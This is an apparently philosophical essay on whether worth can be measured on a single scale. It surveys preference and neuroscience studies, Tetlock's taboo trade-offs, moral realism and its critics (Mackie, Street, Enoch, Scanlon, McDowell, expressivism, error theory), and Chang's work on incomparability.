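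In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that utility functions fitted the stated preferences of more capable models better. They concluded that the models have value systems that their developers did not deliberately give them. But a program that always chose whichever outcome came first alphabetically would also fit a utility function perfectly. A good fit shows that the choices are consistent and helps us predict new ones, but it doesn't show that the utilities measure how good the outcomes are, or any other property that the chooser has detected.

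### Lives and money in the brain

We might learn more from brain scans than from choices about whether people use a single scale. For *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms* (2010), Shenhav and Greene scanned people while they judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. The researchers varied the size of the group and the probability that its members would die if nobody acted. If ten people have a 50 per cent chance of dying, for instance, saving them prevents five deaths on average.

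Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum varied with this expected number of lives. These brain areas also respond to the expected value of money. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), the study had 34 participants and indicates that at least some moral decisions rely on mechanisms the brain also uses for other kinds of choice.

This is evidence only of how people might combine two numbers that the experimenters gave them. Anyone who thinks the number of deaths and their probability both matter has to take account of both, whether or not outcomes have a property of worth. The expected number of deaths is also the same for everyone who reads the question, so it can't explain why some people approve of the sacrifice and others don't.

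In *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much each participant valued the options. They scanned 25 students at the University of Zurich who made two kinds of choice. In one, the students could have 20 Swiss francs now or a larger sum later. In the other, they could end a coma patient's life support and use his organs to save up to ten people, or let those people die. The patient's past varied from no criminal record to serial killing, and the students differed greatly in how much this mattered.

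A formula of the same shape fitted both the moral choices and the choices about money. But there was no correlation between how heavily students discounted delayed money and how heavily they discounted lives for moral reasons. The value of not harming the patient was also associated with activity in different brain areas from the value of money, but the activity that rose with the value of saving the larger group was not specific to moral choices. Ugazio and colleagues therefore think people use some processes only for moral choices and others for choices about money too.

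Both studies are small, and they conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both found some overlap where people were counting lives. Even a clear result could not settle whether worth has one scale. We process light and sound in different parts of the brain, yet we can say, at least roughly, whether a lamp is brighter than a radio is loud. Conversely, someone choosing between an apple and a concert ticket has to reach one decision, so we might find a single signal in her brain when she does, but that would not show that apples and concerts contain different amounts of one substance.

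### Putting a price on a life

People don't always make trade-offs as calmly as they did in the war dilemma. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth find the question offensive, not just hard to answer. This might be evidence that such things don't belong on the same scale as money.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments on the reaction. The first used 127 students recruited from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and purchases that American law forbade, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden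 ones. The libertarians showed little outrage at either kind, but the analysis included only twelve of them.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. People were angriest when he thought for a long time and chose equipment and salaries, with an average outrage of 5.71. They were least angry when he quickly chose to save Johnny, at 1.51. When he saved Johnny after long thought, average outrage was 3.43, even though the outcome was the same.

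In another version, there is one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and a second sick child. People thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. So they did not object to comparing one life with another, but they did object when Robert treated the choice between a life and a sum of money as close.

Tetlock and colleagues explain the outrage with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that refusing to make certain comparisons is part of some relationships. For instance, a man who works out how much money he would take to betray his friend is no longer much of a friend, even if he decides the offer is too low. People who refuse such a comparison may still have an opinion about which option matters more, because Raz's idea concerns what they commit themselves to by being friends or parents.

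Robert's critics plainly had such an opinion. They were angry because they thought the better choice was obvious. If a child's life and a million dollars were incomparable, neither choice would be better, and it would be hard to see why he should be ashamed of choosing the money.

They might instead believe that a life outranks any amount of money. That would be a comparison, but the usual kind of utility function can't represent it. Suppose Maya prefers gaining $100 to no change, and prefers no change to losing her child. The continuity axiom implies that she would accept a gamble between gaining $100 and losing her child if the chance of losing her child were small enough. Someone who gives life absolute priority would reject the gamble however small that chance was.

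Hardly anyone refuses every trade-off between a sacred value and money. A mother who drives her child across town to save money on shoes accepts a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Tetlock and colleagues warn that when a community declares a value sacred, it expresses a preference that its members' choices may contradict. The same paper reports that people's opposition to organ sales softened when experimenters persuaded them that the sales would save lives, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept such trade-offs when someone presents them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

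The evidence therefore points more to a norm than to incomparability. The norm covers more than naming a price aloud, because people blamed Robert for what he was willing to consider, even though he never named a price. There may be good reasons for such a norm, since a manager who hesitates over a million dollars may well choose differently over two million.

This also limits what the experiment can show about a moral utility function. Johnny survived whether or not Robert hesitated, so a function that takes in only who lives and how the hospital spends its money gives both cases the same number. We still think something went wrong when Robert hesitated, as we do when Connie felt indifferent between two dying people, and such numbers leave that out. A utilitarian can reply that we are judging Robert's character and not the outcome, but then she can't use the same function to explain our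 judgement of him.

### Belief in moral facts

None of these experiments asked people whether they believed in moral facts. David Bourget and David Chalmers put the question to professional philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. When the survey asked about more specific theories, naturalist realism came narrowly ahead of non-naturalist realism and constructivism, as Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* reports. (Constructivists think that moral truths depend in some way on what people would accept or agree to.)

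So realism is the majority view among these philosophers, but they disagree about what sort of fact a moral fact is. We also can't infer from their answers how many of them think worth has a scale, since a realist can deny that it does.

In *The Psychology of Meta-ethics* (2008), the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants who were not philosophers that someone disagreed with them about a moral claim, and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken. Participants treated moral claims as more objective than claims about taste or social convention, and nearly as objective as claims about ordinary facts. But they were much more willing to say that neither person had to be mistaken in a disagreement about abortion than in one about robbing a bank.

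This way of asking may not measure belief in realism. Someone who says that two people who disagree about abortion could both be right may mean that there is no fact about it beyond their opinions. But she may instead be imagining that they have different cases in mind, such as a pregnancy that endangers the mother's life and one that doesn't. A realist could give the same answer for that reason, since realists also think that circumstances matter. And someone who says that one of the two must be mistaken may only mean that she strongly disapproves of that person's view.

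*Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2020) describes a study designed to avoid such problems. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on those of most people in their culture. If these answers are typical, realists can't claim that everyone starts out as a realist and that only philosophers have been argued out of it.

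But it is hard to know what is typical when people understand the questions differently. The forum comment *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”* reports considerable evidence that ordinary respondents interpret the same metaethics questions differently, and confidently claims that philosophers did so in the PhilPapers survey too. Philosophers have at least met the distinction between what is true regardless of what anyone thinks and what is true because people think it. Someone who first meets it in a questionnaire may have to make up an opinion on the spot, and different wording could produce a different one.

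## What an account of worth as real and irreducible must explain

Someone who thinks that worth is real, and that it isn't happiness or any other natural property, has to explain how it fits in with everything else. That means explaining why things never differ in worth without also differing in some other way, how anyone could know about worth, and why it should make any difference to what we do. Opponents think these explanations can't be given, and some philosophers have tried to keep what is attractive in the view while having less to explain.

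### No moral difference without another difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongs his clients by embezzling their money. It seems impossible that a second embezzlement exactly like the first, with the same sum, trust, use of the money and consequences, could be right. This illustrates supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way.

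The weak version of the principle applies only within one possible world (a complete way things might have been). It would allow rightness to go with producing the most happiness in one world and with obeying Kant's rules in another. Philosophers usually want a stronger version. *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism* (Väyrynen 2016) illustrates it with Hare's example of St Francis. If he was good, then a perfect duplicate of him, with the same character and the same life, would have to be good too, whether real or merely possible. The strong version therefore contains "necessarily" twice: necessarily, anything with a moral property has some other property such that, necessarily, anything with that other property also has the moral property.

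Simon Blackburn used supervenience against moral realism in the 1970s and 1980s. Applied to the embezzlement, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who understands moral words knows that acts alike in every natural way are alike morally.
2. But we can't tell from the meanings of words which natural descriptions go with "wrong". Someone who thinks this embezzlement was fine may be a bad judge of conduct, but her English may be perfect.
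3. So, as far as meaning goes, there could be a world where every act of exactly this kind is wrong, and another where every such act is right.
4. But there couldn't be a world where some of these acts are wrong and others are right.

Blackburn thought realists couldn't explain why there are no such mixed worlds. If wrongness is a property that might or might not accompany these acts, why couldn't it accompany only some of them?

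A realist can answer by comparing wrongness to an exam mark. Before we see a fair examiner's mark scheme, we know that two identical scripts will get the same mark, but not which mark. This isn't puzzling, because the marks depend on the answers. The realist can say that wrongness depends on natural features in the same way, and that anyone who understands the word knows this without knowing the details. Naturalists can reply more simply that if wrongness is itself a natural property, then acts alike in every natural way are also alike in wrongness. Väyrynen therefore thinks that Blackburn went too far in attacking all realists at once.

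Non-naturalists still have to explain the mark scheme. Väyrynen mostly follows Tristram McPherson in stating the challenge, which has three premises:

1. Strong supervenience is true.
2. A non-naturalist has to accept it as an unexplained connection between two quite different kinds of property.
3. Unexplained necessary connections between quite different kinds of property count heavily against a theory.

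The third premise doesn't rule out every odd necessity. A brick is necessarily identical to itself, but nobody finds this mysterious, because everything is identical to itself. McPherson concludes in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* that the non-naturalist has few attractive ways to respond.

One response is that supervenience is part of what moral words mean. Väyrynen compares this to saying that magnets attract iron by definition. Even if they did, we would still want to know how. Meaning could at best explain the first "necessarily" in the strong principle, that a wrong act always has *some* feature that guarantees its wrongness. The challenge is to explain the second, which links particular features to wrongness, and nobody thinks those links are true by definition.

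Russ Shafer-Landau suggested that natural facts make up each moral fact. Jane's generosity may consist entirely in her readiness to help people in need without expecting anything back, while someone else's consists in different natural facts. If so, generosity can't vary without a natural difference. But a statue made entirely of clay isn't a further kind of stuff beyond the clay. Similarly, if Jane's generosity consists entirely of natural facts, it is hard to see why it isn't natural too.

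David Enoch, a leading non-naturalist, holds that there are basic, necessary moral laws that specify which natural features make acts wrong. But he has no further explanation for why these laws hold rather than others.

Gideon Rosen would rather give up strong supervenience. He thinks there is a possible world exactly like ours in every non-moral way in which act-utilitarianism is true. In that world, anyone who spends an evening reading philosophy when she could have been licking stamps for Oxfam acts wrongly. He thinks supervenience appeals to us because our moral principles would have held however the natural facts had turned out. Similarly, many philosophers think the laws of physics could have been different, though nothing we do could change them.

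Jamie Dreier objects that Rosen's view leaves too much to luck. If Rosen is right, there is a possible world where parents love their children exactly as we do and this is monstrous, though they are just as confident as we are that it is good. It is very hard to believe that we are just lucky not to live in that world. So non-naturalists seem better off keeping strong supervenience and admitting that they can't fully explain it, which is a serious weakness in their view but not a contradiction.

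### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie presented the best-known version of the other two problems, about knowledge and motivation, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* separates what he called the argument from queerness into two strands, that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. *The Argument from Queerness* divides his case further into several arguments, each about a feature of value that seems to have no place in a scientific picture of the world.

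One such feature is the power to motivate. Mackie thought that if something were objectively good, anyone who knew this would have to be moved to pursue it. Nothing in physics is like this. A person can, for example, know the boiling point of water without wanting to do anything about it.

A realist can reply that people often know what they ought to do and aren't moved to do it. A man with severe depression may know that he ought to answer his daughter's letters and feel no inclination to do it. So moral facts don't have to make anyone do anything. But the realist also thinks that the man has a reason to write whether or not he wants to, and that a torturer has a reason to stop even if he is enjoying himself. Reasons like these may still be strange. Laws also apply to people who don't care about them, but we can explain this by what legislators and police do. We can't explain the reason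 not to torture in the same way, because no legislature enacted it.

Reasons for belief seem to have the same sort of authority. Someone who sees heavy rain through the window has a reason to believe that it is raining, even if she has planned a picnic. If such reasons are too strange to exist, nobody has a reason to believe Mackie's conclusion either. Mackie's defenders can answer that having a "reason to believe" something only means that the evidence makes it likely, which isn't strange. The realist will then ask why anyone should believe what is likely, which is another question about what people ought to do regardless of what they want.

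Realists often compare moral knowledge to arithmetic. Nobody has seen the number 7, but we know that it is prime, and we didn't need a special faculty to find out. The comparison helps, but moral disputes such as the one over abortion can't be settled by proof, as most mathematical disputes can. Mackie also asked how we know that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, if this isn't true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his questions here are more a research agenda than an argument, since he didn't show that realists can't answer them.

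### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives a reason to think the problem of knowledge is worse than Mackie made it out to be. Natural selection has hugely influenced what people value. For example, parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. Realists believe in truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. As Skarsaune explains in a reply to Street, they have to either assert or deny that these truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped what people value.

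If they deny it, we could have true moral beliefs only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our moral beliefs could have been different. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people had grown up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

If realists assert a relation, the obvious one is tracking, the idea that our ancestors may have survived because they recognised moral truths, just as they survived because they noticed tigers. Street thinks this is unacceptable as science. We can't explain why noticing tigers was useful without mentioning tigers, but we can explain why caring about children was useful without supposing that children are really worth caring about. Parents who cared about their children fed them, which helped the children survive.

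*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends tracking and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Enoch and Skarsaune look for a different relation between our beliefs and value. Skarsaune supposes that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Evolution made us like pleasure and dislike pain because this helped our ancestors survive. If so, it gave us many true beliefs about value, even though nobody ever detected goodness. Enoch argues similarly from the claim that survival is usually good.

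The argument assumes a moral belief that we have partly because of evolution. That isn't obviously a fault, since we can't check our eyesight without using our eyes at some point. But Darwin's bee-like people could likewise argue that killing brothers is good and that evolution fortunately made them approve of it. So Skarsaune's reply shows that a realist who already has roughly the right values can explain how she came to have them, but it gives someone with the wrong values no way to find out that they are wrong.

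Another common reply, which *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses, is that Street's argument would also defeat realism about reasons for belief. If we can't accept that result, her argument is flawed. But the two cases may differ, because it is easier to see how evolution could have favoured sensitivity to evidence. A creature that believed things on good evidence would more often be right about dangers such as tigers.

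Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes. If she is right, it is no coincidence that our values are roughly correct, because evolution shaped our attitudes and what is valuable follows from them. She argues that even the badness of pain depends on us in a way realists deny, which may be the hardest part of her view to accept.

### Enoch on deliberation

The arguments so far only defend non-naturalism. Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) also offers a positive reason to believe in irreducible normative truths. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations need them. Enoch thinks we can also be justified in believing in something because we need it to deliberate.

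Suppose a student can't decide whether to study law or philosophy. She would just pick between two identical packets of cereal, because she doesn't think either is better. But with careers, she tries to find out which choice makes the most sense, and she thinks she could get it wrong. Enoch argues that anyone who deliberates like this is committed to the existence of reasons to discover. People can't give up deliberating, just as they can't give up trying to understand the world. So if we may believe in electrons because we need them to explain things, we may believe in reasons because we need them to make decisions.

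If this argument works, worth doesn't have to pass the tests that temperature passed. It could be real even if it predicted and caused nothing. But needing a belief isn't usually evidence for it. A lost walker may need to believe that there is a hut nearby in order to keep going, whether or not there is one. Enoch replies that explanation has the same problem, because we assume that good explanations tend to be true and can't show this without relying on explanations. That is fair, but if a physicist is wrong about electrons, some of her predictions will probably fail. The student has no comparable way to discover that she is wrong to think there are reasons for her to find.

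Enoch also has to show that the truths someone needs when choosing between law and philosophy are irreducible. She might only want to know what she would choose if she were fully informed, and a naturalist like Railton could account for that. Enoch answers that she is thinking about the options themselves, not about her own desires, and that reasons seem too different from natural facts to be the same thing. The first point is right about how deliberation feels. The second relies on a sense of obvious difference, which also misled people who thought heat was a fluid called caloric rather than the motion of molecules.

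It is also unclear whether such truths would help her. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about ethics as an anti-realist, imagines learning that, according to a special realm of normative facts, he should kill babies. He doubts that this would settle whether to do it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) similarly suggests that normative knowledge may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling deliberation. Enoch could reply that anyone who really believed she ought to do something, all things considered, would have nothing left to deliberate about. That seems right about "ought" as we use it. But then a fact counts as one about what she ought to do only if it settles the question, and Enoch still has to explain how any fact could do that.

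His student's reasons also needn't be moral, since someone who believes that nothing has moral worth can still deliberate about her career. Enoch has a separate argument for objective morality. Roughly, if two friends want to see different films, neither should simply insist, but if one of them wants to torment a dog, the other may insist that he doesn't. If moral views were only preferences, both disagreements would call for a compromise.

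### Truths without extra objects

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon agree with Enoch that truths about reasons are irreducible. According to Kirchin, Parfit thought that we can't explain what a reason is in other terms, and that we understand the idea from examples and from how it relates to similar ideas. But Parfit and Scanlon deny that such truths require anything extra in the world. Similarly, there are infinitely many prime numbers, but a list of everything in the universe wouldn't have to include them.

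Scanlon set out this view in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He thinks that each subject has its own standards for deciding what is true, and that mathematics and ethics don't need support from physics as long as they don't contradict it. Astrologers can't defend themselves this way, because they make claims about physical events.

Scanlon also has an explanation of supervenience. Suppose the edge of a piece of metal is sharp, and this is a reason for me not to press my hand against it. Scanlon calls truths like this mixed, because they depend partly on an ordinary fact, that the edge is sharp. The other part is a pure normative truth: if the edge were sharp, that would be a reason for someone in my situation not to press on it. This would be true even if every edge in the world were blunt. He writes such truths in the form

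R(p, x, c, a)

which means roughly that if p were true and person x were in circumstances c, then p would be a reason for x to do a. He thinks that pure truths, if they hold at all, hold necessarily. Since they never vary, my reasons can change only if the ordinary facts do. In terms of the exam, the mark scheme is fixed, so the marks can't change unless the answers change.

But Väyrynen, drawing on Mark Schroeder, objects that every pure truth is itself an unexplained necessary connection between a fact, a person, a situation and an act. We can explain why sharpness counts against pressing on the edge, rather than in favour of it, by saying that sharp edges cut and cuts hurt, but then we have to explain why pain counts against anything. At some point Scanlon has to say that it just does. Explanations in arithmetic also end somewhere, but they end in a short list of axioms, and nobody has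 a comparable list for reasons.

It isn't clear whether his view escapes Street's dilemma. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that he avoids her original version, because he doesn't claim that our attitudes track moral truth. But it argues that another version applies to him.

Scanlon also has trouble with people who follow different standards. Imagine a community that agrees with us about all the physical facts but talks about "shreasons", and says that a stranger's pain is no shreason to help him. Its members don't contradict physics, and they may not contradict us, because they aren't talking about reasons. Scanlon can say that they ignore their reasons, but they can equally say that we ignore our shreasons. Realists usually want more than this. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* raises a related objection to Timothy Williamson's view that realism follows from fairly ordinary metaphysics.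 It agrees that this kind of realism is easy to establish, but denies that it is all that realists have wanted.

### McDowell on colour and cruelty

John McDowell thinks Mackie looked for the wrong sort of property. Mackie imagined values as like shapes, which we can understand without mentioning anyone's reactions. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell compares values to colours. We can't explain what it is to be red without mentioning how red things look to people. But a tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, and someone who sees it under a blue lamp can be wrong about its colour. So a property can be real even if we can understand it only through our responses to it.

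McDowell points out that a red thing tends to *cause* a certain experience, while a good thing *merits* a certain response. Danger is more like goodness in this respect. Some people fear harmless spiders, and others don't fear a frozen lake that is about to crack, but only the lake merits fear.

This deals with some of Mackie's worries. If cruelty merits horror, we can see why people who recognise cruelty are usually moved by it, and recognising it takes no special faculty beyond the sensitivity people acquire as they grow up. But "merits" is a normative word. The bee-like people would say that brothers merit killing, and we can't correct them by describing our own reactions. McDowell doesn't think we can, or need to, justify our values from a standpoint outside them all. Someone who wanted worth to be independent of human sensibility will feel that McDowell has given up the main point.

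Another of McDowell's arguments concerns thick concepts. Words for these concepts, such as "cruel", "brave" and "tactless", both describe and evaluate, while "good" and "wrong" convey very little about what a thing is like. Williams thought philosophers had neglected such words, and many of his opponents hoped to divide their meaning into a description and an evaluation. For instance, "cruel" might mean "causes suffering" plus an expression of disapproval.

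McDowell doubted that we can find the descriptive part of a word like "cruel". A dentist can cause suffering without being cruel. A girl who invites everyone in her class except one to a party may be cruel, though she never touches the child she leaves out. We could add conditions about intention and indifference, but people would soon think of new exceptions. McDowell thought that someone who had no idea why cruelty matters couldn't work out how to apply the word to new cases, because cruel acts may have nothing in common that we can describe in neutral terms.

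Blackburn replied that the same is true of comedy. Funny things may have nothing in common except that they amuse us, but we don't conclude that funniness is a property that exists apart from our amusement. People can also learn thick words whose evaluation they reject. A historian may know exactly which women a Victorian clergyman would have called "unchaste" without thinking any worse of them. McDowell can plausibly say that the historian first had to understand the clergyman's outlook from the inside, but she could do that even if his outlook were mistaken.

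The argument makes it doubtful that anyone can translate "cruel" into neutral terms, but it doesn't prove that cruelty is an irreducible property. It also fits cruelty much better than it fits the worth of an outcome, because we learn to see cruelty by living among other people, and nobody learns in this way to see how good it would be for a population to be twice as large.

### Passing the buck to reasons

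Some philosophers think that reasons, rather than worth, are basic. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to treat it in certain ways. This is called the buck-passing account because the reasons come from the properties that make a thing good, not from its goodness. The pleasure of a holiday is a reason to go, and the holiday's goodness isn't a second one. This fits what we found earlier about Kraut's double counting.

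Another advantage of the account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it can relate the different uses of "good" that Geach and Thomson insisted on separating. One can opener is better than another if we have weightier reasons to choose it when we want a can opener. One treatment is better for a patient if we have weightier reasons to choose it on her behalf. One state of affairs is better than another if we have weightier reasons to prefer it.

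Buck-passers must specify which responses they mean, because reasons to dread a thing don't make it good. Even when they specify a response such as admiration, they face a famous counterexample. Suppose a spiteful demon promises to cure a thousand sick children if we admire him, which gives us an excellent reason to do so. If being admirable is just having properties that give people reasons for admiration, then his willingness to cure the children in return makes him admirable. But he is still spiteful. In other versions, someone pays us to desire a bad thing, or threatens our families unless we do.

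A natural reply is that these are reasons of the wrong kind. Some philosophers distinguish reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the benefits of having it. But that distinction doesn't cover a similar case in the same encyclopedia, which involves no attitude. If a demon will kill your family unless you cheat at a game, you have a very good reason to cheat, but that doesn't make cheating a correct move. In chess, we can consult the rules to see which moves are correct. With admiration, we need some other standard, and if that standard is whether the demon is really admirable, the explanation is circular.

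Even if buck-passers solve this problem, explaining worth in terms of reasons raises the same questions about reasons. Anyone who thinks reasons are irreducible still has to explain why they supervene on natural facts and how we know about them.

### Explaining the judgement

Expressivists explain judgments of worth without needing a property of worth. If calling an act wrong expresses disapproval, that explains why people who call an act wrong usually avoid it. Expressivism also avoids the coincidence Street objects to, because disapproval isn't an attempt to detect anything.

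Expressivists also claim to explain supervenience. Hare said we use moral language partly to teach our standards, and that nobody could learn a standard from someone who condemned one act and praised its exact duplicate. Blackburn said attitudes that differed between exact duplicates couldn't guide our decisions. Critics reply that the usefulness of consistency doesn't make it part of the meaning of moral words. Also, a teacher needs to be consistent only about situations her pupils might meet, whereas supervenience covers every possible world.

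Geach raised a different problem, in work from the 1960s that built on an idea of the logician Gottlob Frege. He gave roughly this inference:

1. Tormenting the cat is bad.
2. If tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. In line 1, the speaker disapproves of tormenting the cat. But someone can accept line 2 without disapproving of it, since accepting that line only means accepting what follows *if* tormenting the cat is bad. So if "bad" gets its meaning from the disapproval a speaker expresses, it means different things in the two lines. The inference would then be as faulty as that of someone standing beside a river who says, "This is a bank; if this is a bank, we can get cash here; so we can get cash here."

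Blackburn suggested that line 2 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of tormenting the cat while not disapproving of getting your brother to do it. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 then has the combination she disapproves of. That is a fault, but people often have attitudes they disapprove of, such as envy, and we call them weak or muddled, not illogical. Allan Gibbard does better by treating moral judgements as something like plans. If I plan to leave by noon and also plan to stay until evening, I can't carry out both plans, and this looks more like a contradiction. Expressivists have built increasingly elaborate systems of this kind, and some may work. But they have to construct a logic for moral judgements, while those of us who treat "bad" as the name of a property can use ordinary logic.

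Blackburn also wants to keep saying that cruelty is *really* wrong, and would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. He calls this project quasi-realism, and he thinks an expressivist can earn the right to talk this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier sees a difficulty for quasi-realists who say that acts have moral properties. They seem to need an explanation of why the properties themselves supervene, but so far they have explained only why our judgements should be consistent.

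### Nothing to explain

Error theorists such as Mackie avoid these difficulties by agreeing with realists about what moral words mean and denying that anything has the properties those words describe. They can point to evolution and the usefulness of shared rules to explain why people believe otherwise.

Error theorists can also explain supervenience easily, because if nothing has any moral properties, no two things can differ in them. But supervenience also applies to merely possible acts, so error theorists have to say that nothing could have had worth, not just that nothing happens to have it. If supervenience is a truth about meaning, they may have to say that the idea of worth itself rules out anything having it.

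The main problem with error theory is that it implies the claim "torturing a child for fun would be wrong" is not true. Error theorists don't think it would be permissible either, since that is another moral claim, but few people will find this comforting. *Ethics Without Errors* argues against a universal error theory on the ground that there is nothing illegitimate about adopting an ethical point of view. An error theorist might agree and say we can adopt one because it is useful or because we care about other people, without supposing that we learn any facts from it.

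Carlsmith asks what ethics would be for in that case. In his example, many people find three claims plausible: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit rather than give the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. These can't all be true, so a realist has to give up one. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths might prefer to stop thinking about it and buy the suit.

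He finds two common answers too weak. The first is that anti-realists simply like their values to be consistent, but then it is hard to see why this preference should outweigh their other concerns, such as suffering and death. The second is that people with inconsistent preferences will lose money by trading in circles, but this seldom happens in real life, and they might gain more from practising public speaking than from making their preferences consistent. A person who gives up a preference for the sake of consistency also loses something she really cared about.

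Carlsmith prefers an answer with three parts. One is that ethics helps us learn what it is possible to be, because nobody, however free, can follow a policy that contradicts itself. Another is that it helps us see what we already are. A man who says he treats all men equally but owns slaves has a false picture of himself, and a simple argument can show him this.

The third part is choosing. Imagine someone who is horrified to hear about a dog that lives in a tiny crate, but feels nothing when she remembers that the pork on her plate came from a pig in similar conditions. She realizes that she reacts only to animals her culture cares about. She could accept this about herself and go on eating, or she could look again at what horrified her about the dog and put down the pork because the pig suffered too. If she puts down the pork, Carlsmith thinks it would be right to say she cares about pigs,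 even if she still feels nothing, because what we choose partly determines what we value.

This explains why an anti-realist might do ethics, but not why anyone must. If the woman looks again and carries on eating, Carlsmith can say she now knows what she is doing, but it is harder for him to say she is making a mistake. He admits that anti-realists struggle to make sense of "getting it right", which often seems most important when people confront a factory farm or a concentration camp. He also admits that looking closely at such things pulls him towards realism. One reader answered that anti-realists should do ethics because they might be wrong about anti-realism.

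### What each view costs

These views give up different things, and none of them is free:

| View | What it buys | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch's non-naturalism | Right answers that don't depend on what anyone wants | Moral laws with no further explanation, and a lucky match between evolution and moral truth |
| Parfit's and Scanlon's irreducible truths | Right answers without extra objects in the world | Unexplained truths about reasons, and little to say to people who follow other standards |
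| McDowell's comparison with colour | Values that we can perceive and be wrong about | Independence from human sensibility |
| Buck-passing | One basic idea in place of several kinds of goodness | The same debts about reasons, and a need to exclude the demon's rewards |
| Expressivism | Moral motivation without mysterious properties | A new account of moral logic |
| Error theory | No moral properties to explain | The truth of every claim that something has worth |

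Which drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on what someone is surest of. If she is more certain that torturing a child is wrong than she is of any principle against unexplained necessities, she can reasonably accept some unexplained necessities. Physicists also accept basic laws that they can't explain. But they accept those laws because of what the laws explain, whereas the reason to accept Enoch's moral laws would have to be that they are indispensable to deliberation.

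Even the strongest form of realism about worth doesn't provide a scale for measuring it. A student may have more reason to study law than philosophy without any number measuring how much more. Buck-passers come closest to providing a scale because they talk about the weight of reasons, but "weight" is a metaphor until someone explains how to compare the weights of different reasons and add them up.

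## How to choose without a single scale of worth

A hospital has to decide which patient to treat first, even if nobody can put a number on how good each option is. So anyone who gives up the moral utility function has to explain how people should choose without one.

The philosopher Ruth Chang separates two problems in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013). Two values may lack a common unit, so it makes no sense to call fairness twenty units more valuable than pleasure, or two options may be incomparable, meaning we can't rank them at all. The first problem doesn't prevent choice, because one option can be better than another even if we can't say by how much. Chang adds that even someone who aims at the best consequences needn't measure all values in one unit, because what makes consequences best can vary from one choice to the next. Incomparability is a more serious problem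 because it seems to leave us with no reason to choose one option over the other.

### Two careers and a pay rise

The usual evidence for incomparability comes from what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call her Nina. The argument goes like this:

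1. Neither career would be better for Nina than the other.
2. The law firm now offers her £500 a year more. The better-paid legal job is better than the original one.
3. But it still isn't better than the career in music.
4. If law and music had been equally good, the better-paid legal job would have been better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good, and neither is better.

Weights illustrate the fourth step. If two bags balance exactly, adding a grape to one tips the scales. But a slight improvement to one of Nina's careers doesn't make it better than the other.

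Someone might reply that one career is better, and that Nina would see this if she knew how both would turn out. That may be true of careers, but the argument also works with things people know well. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang mentions choosing between an afternoon at a museum and one hiking in the woods. Someone who has done both many times may still be undecided, and a free cup of coffee at the museum needn't settle it.

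Broome and others think the problem is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether law is better for Nina than music. On this view, "better", "worse" and "equally good" cover every case, but it can be indeterminate which of them applies. Broome also argued that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, and that we should reject incomparability because nobody can deny vagueness. According to the encyclopedia, his argument relies on a controversial principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples.

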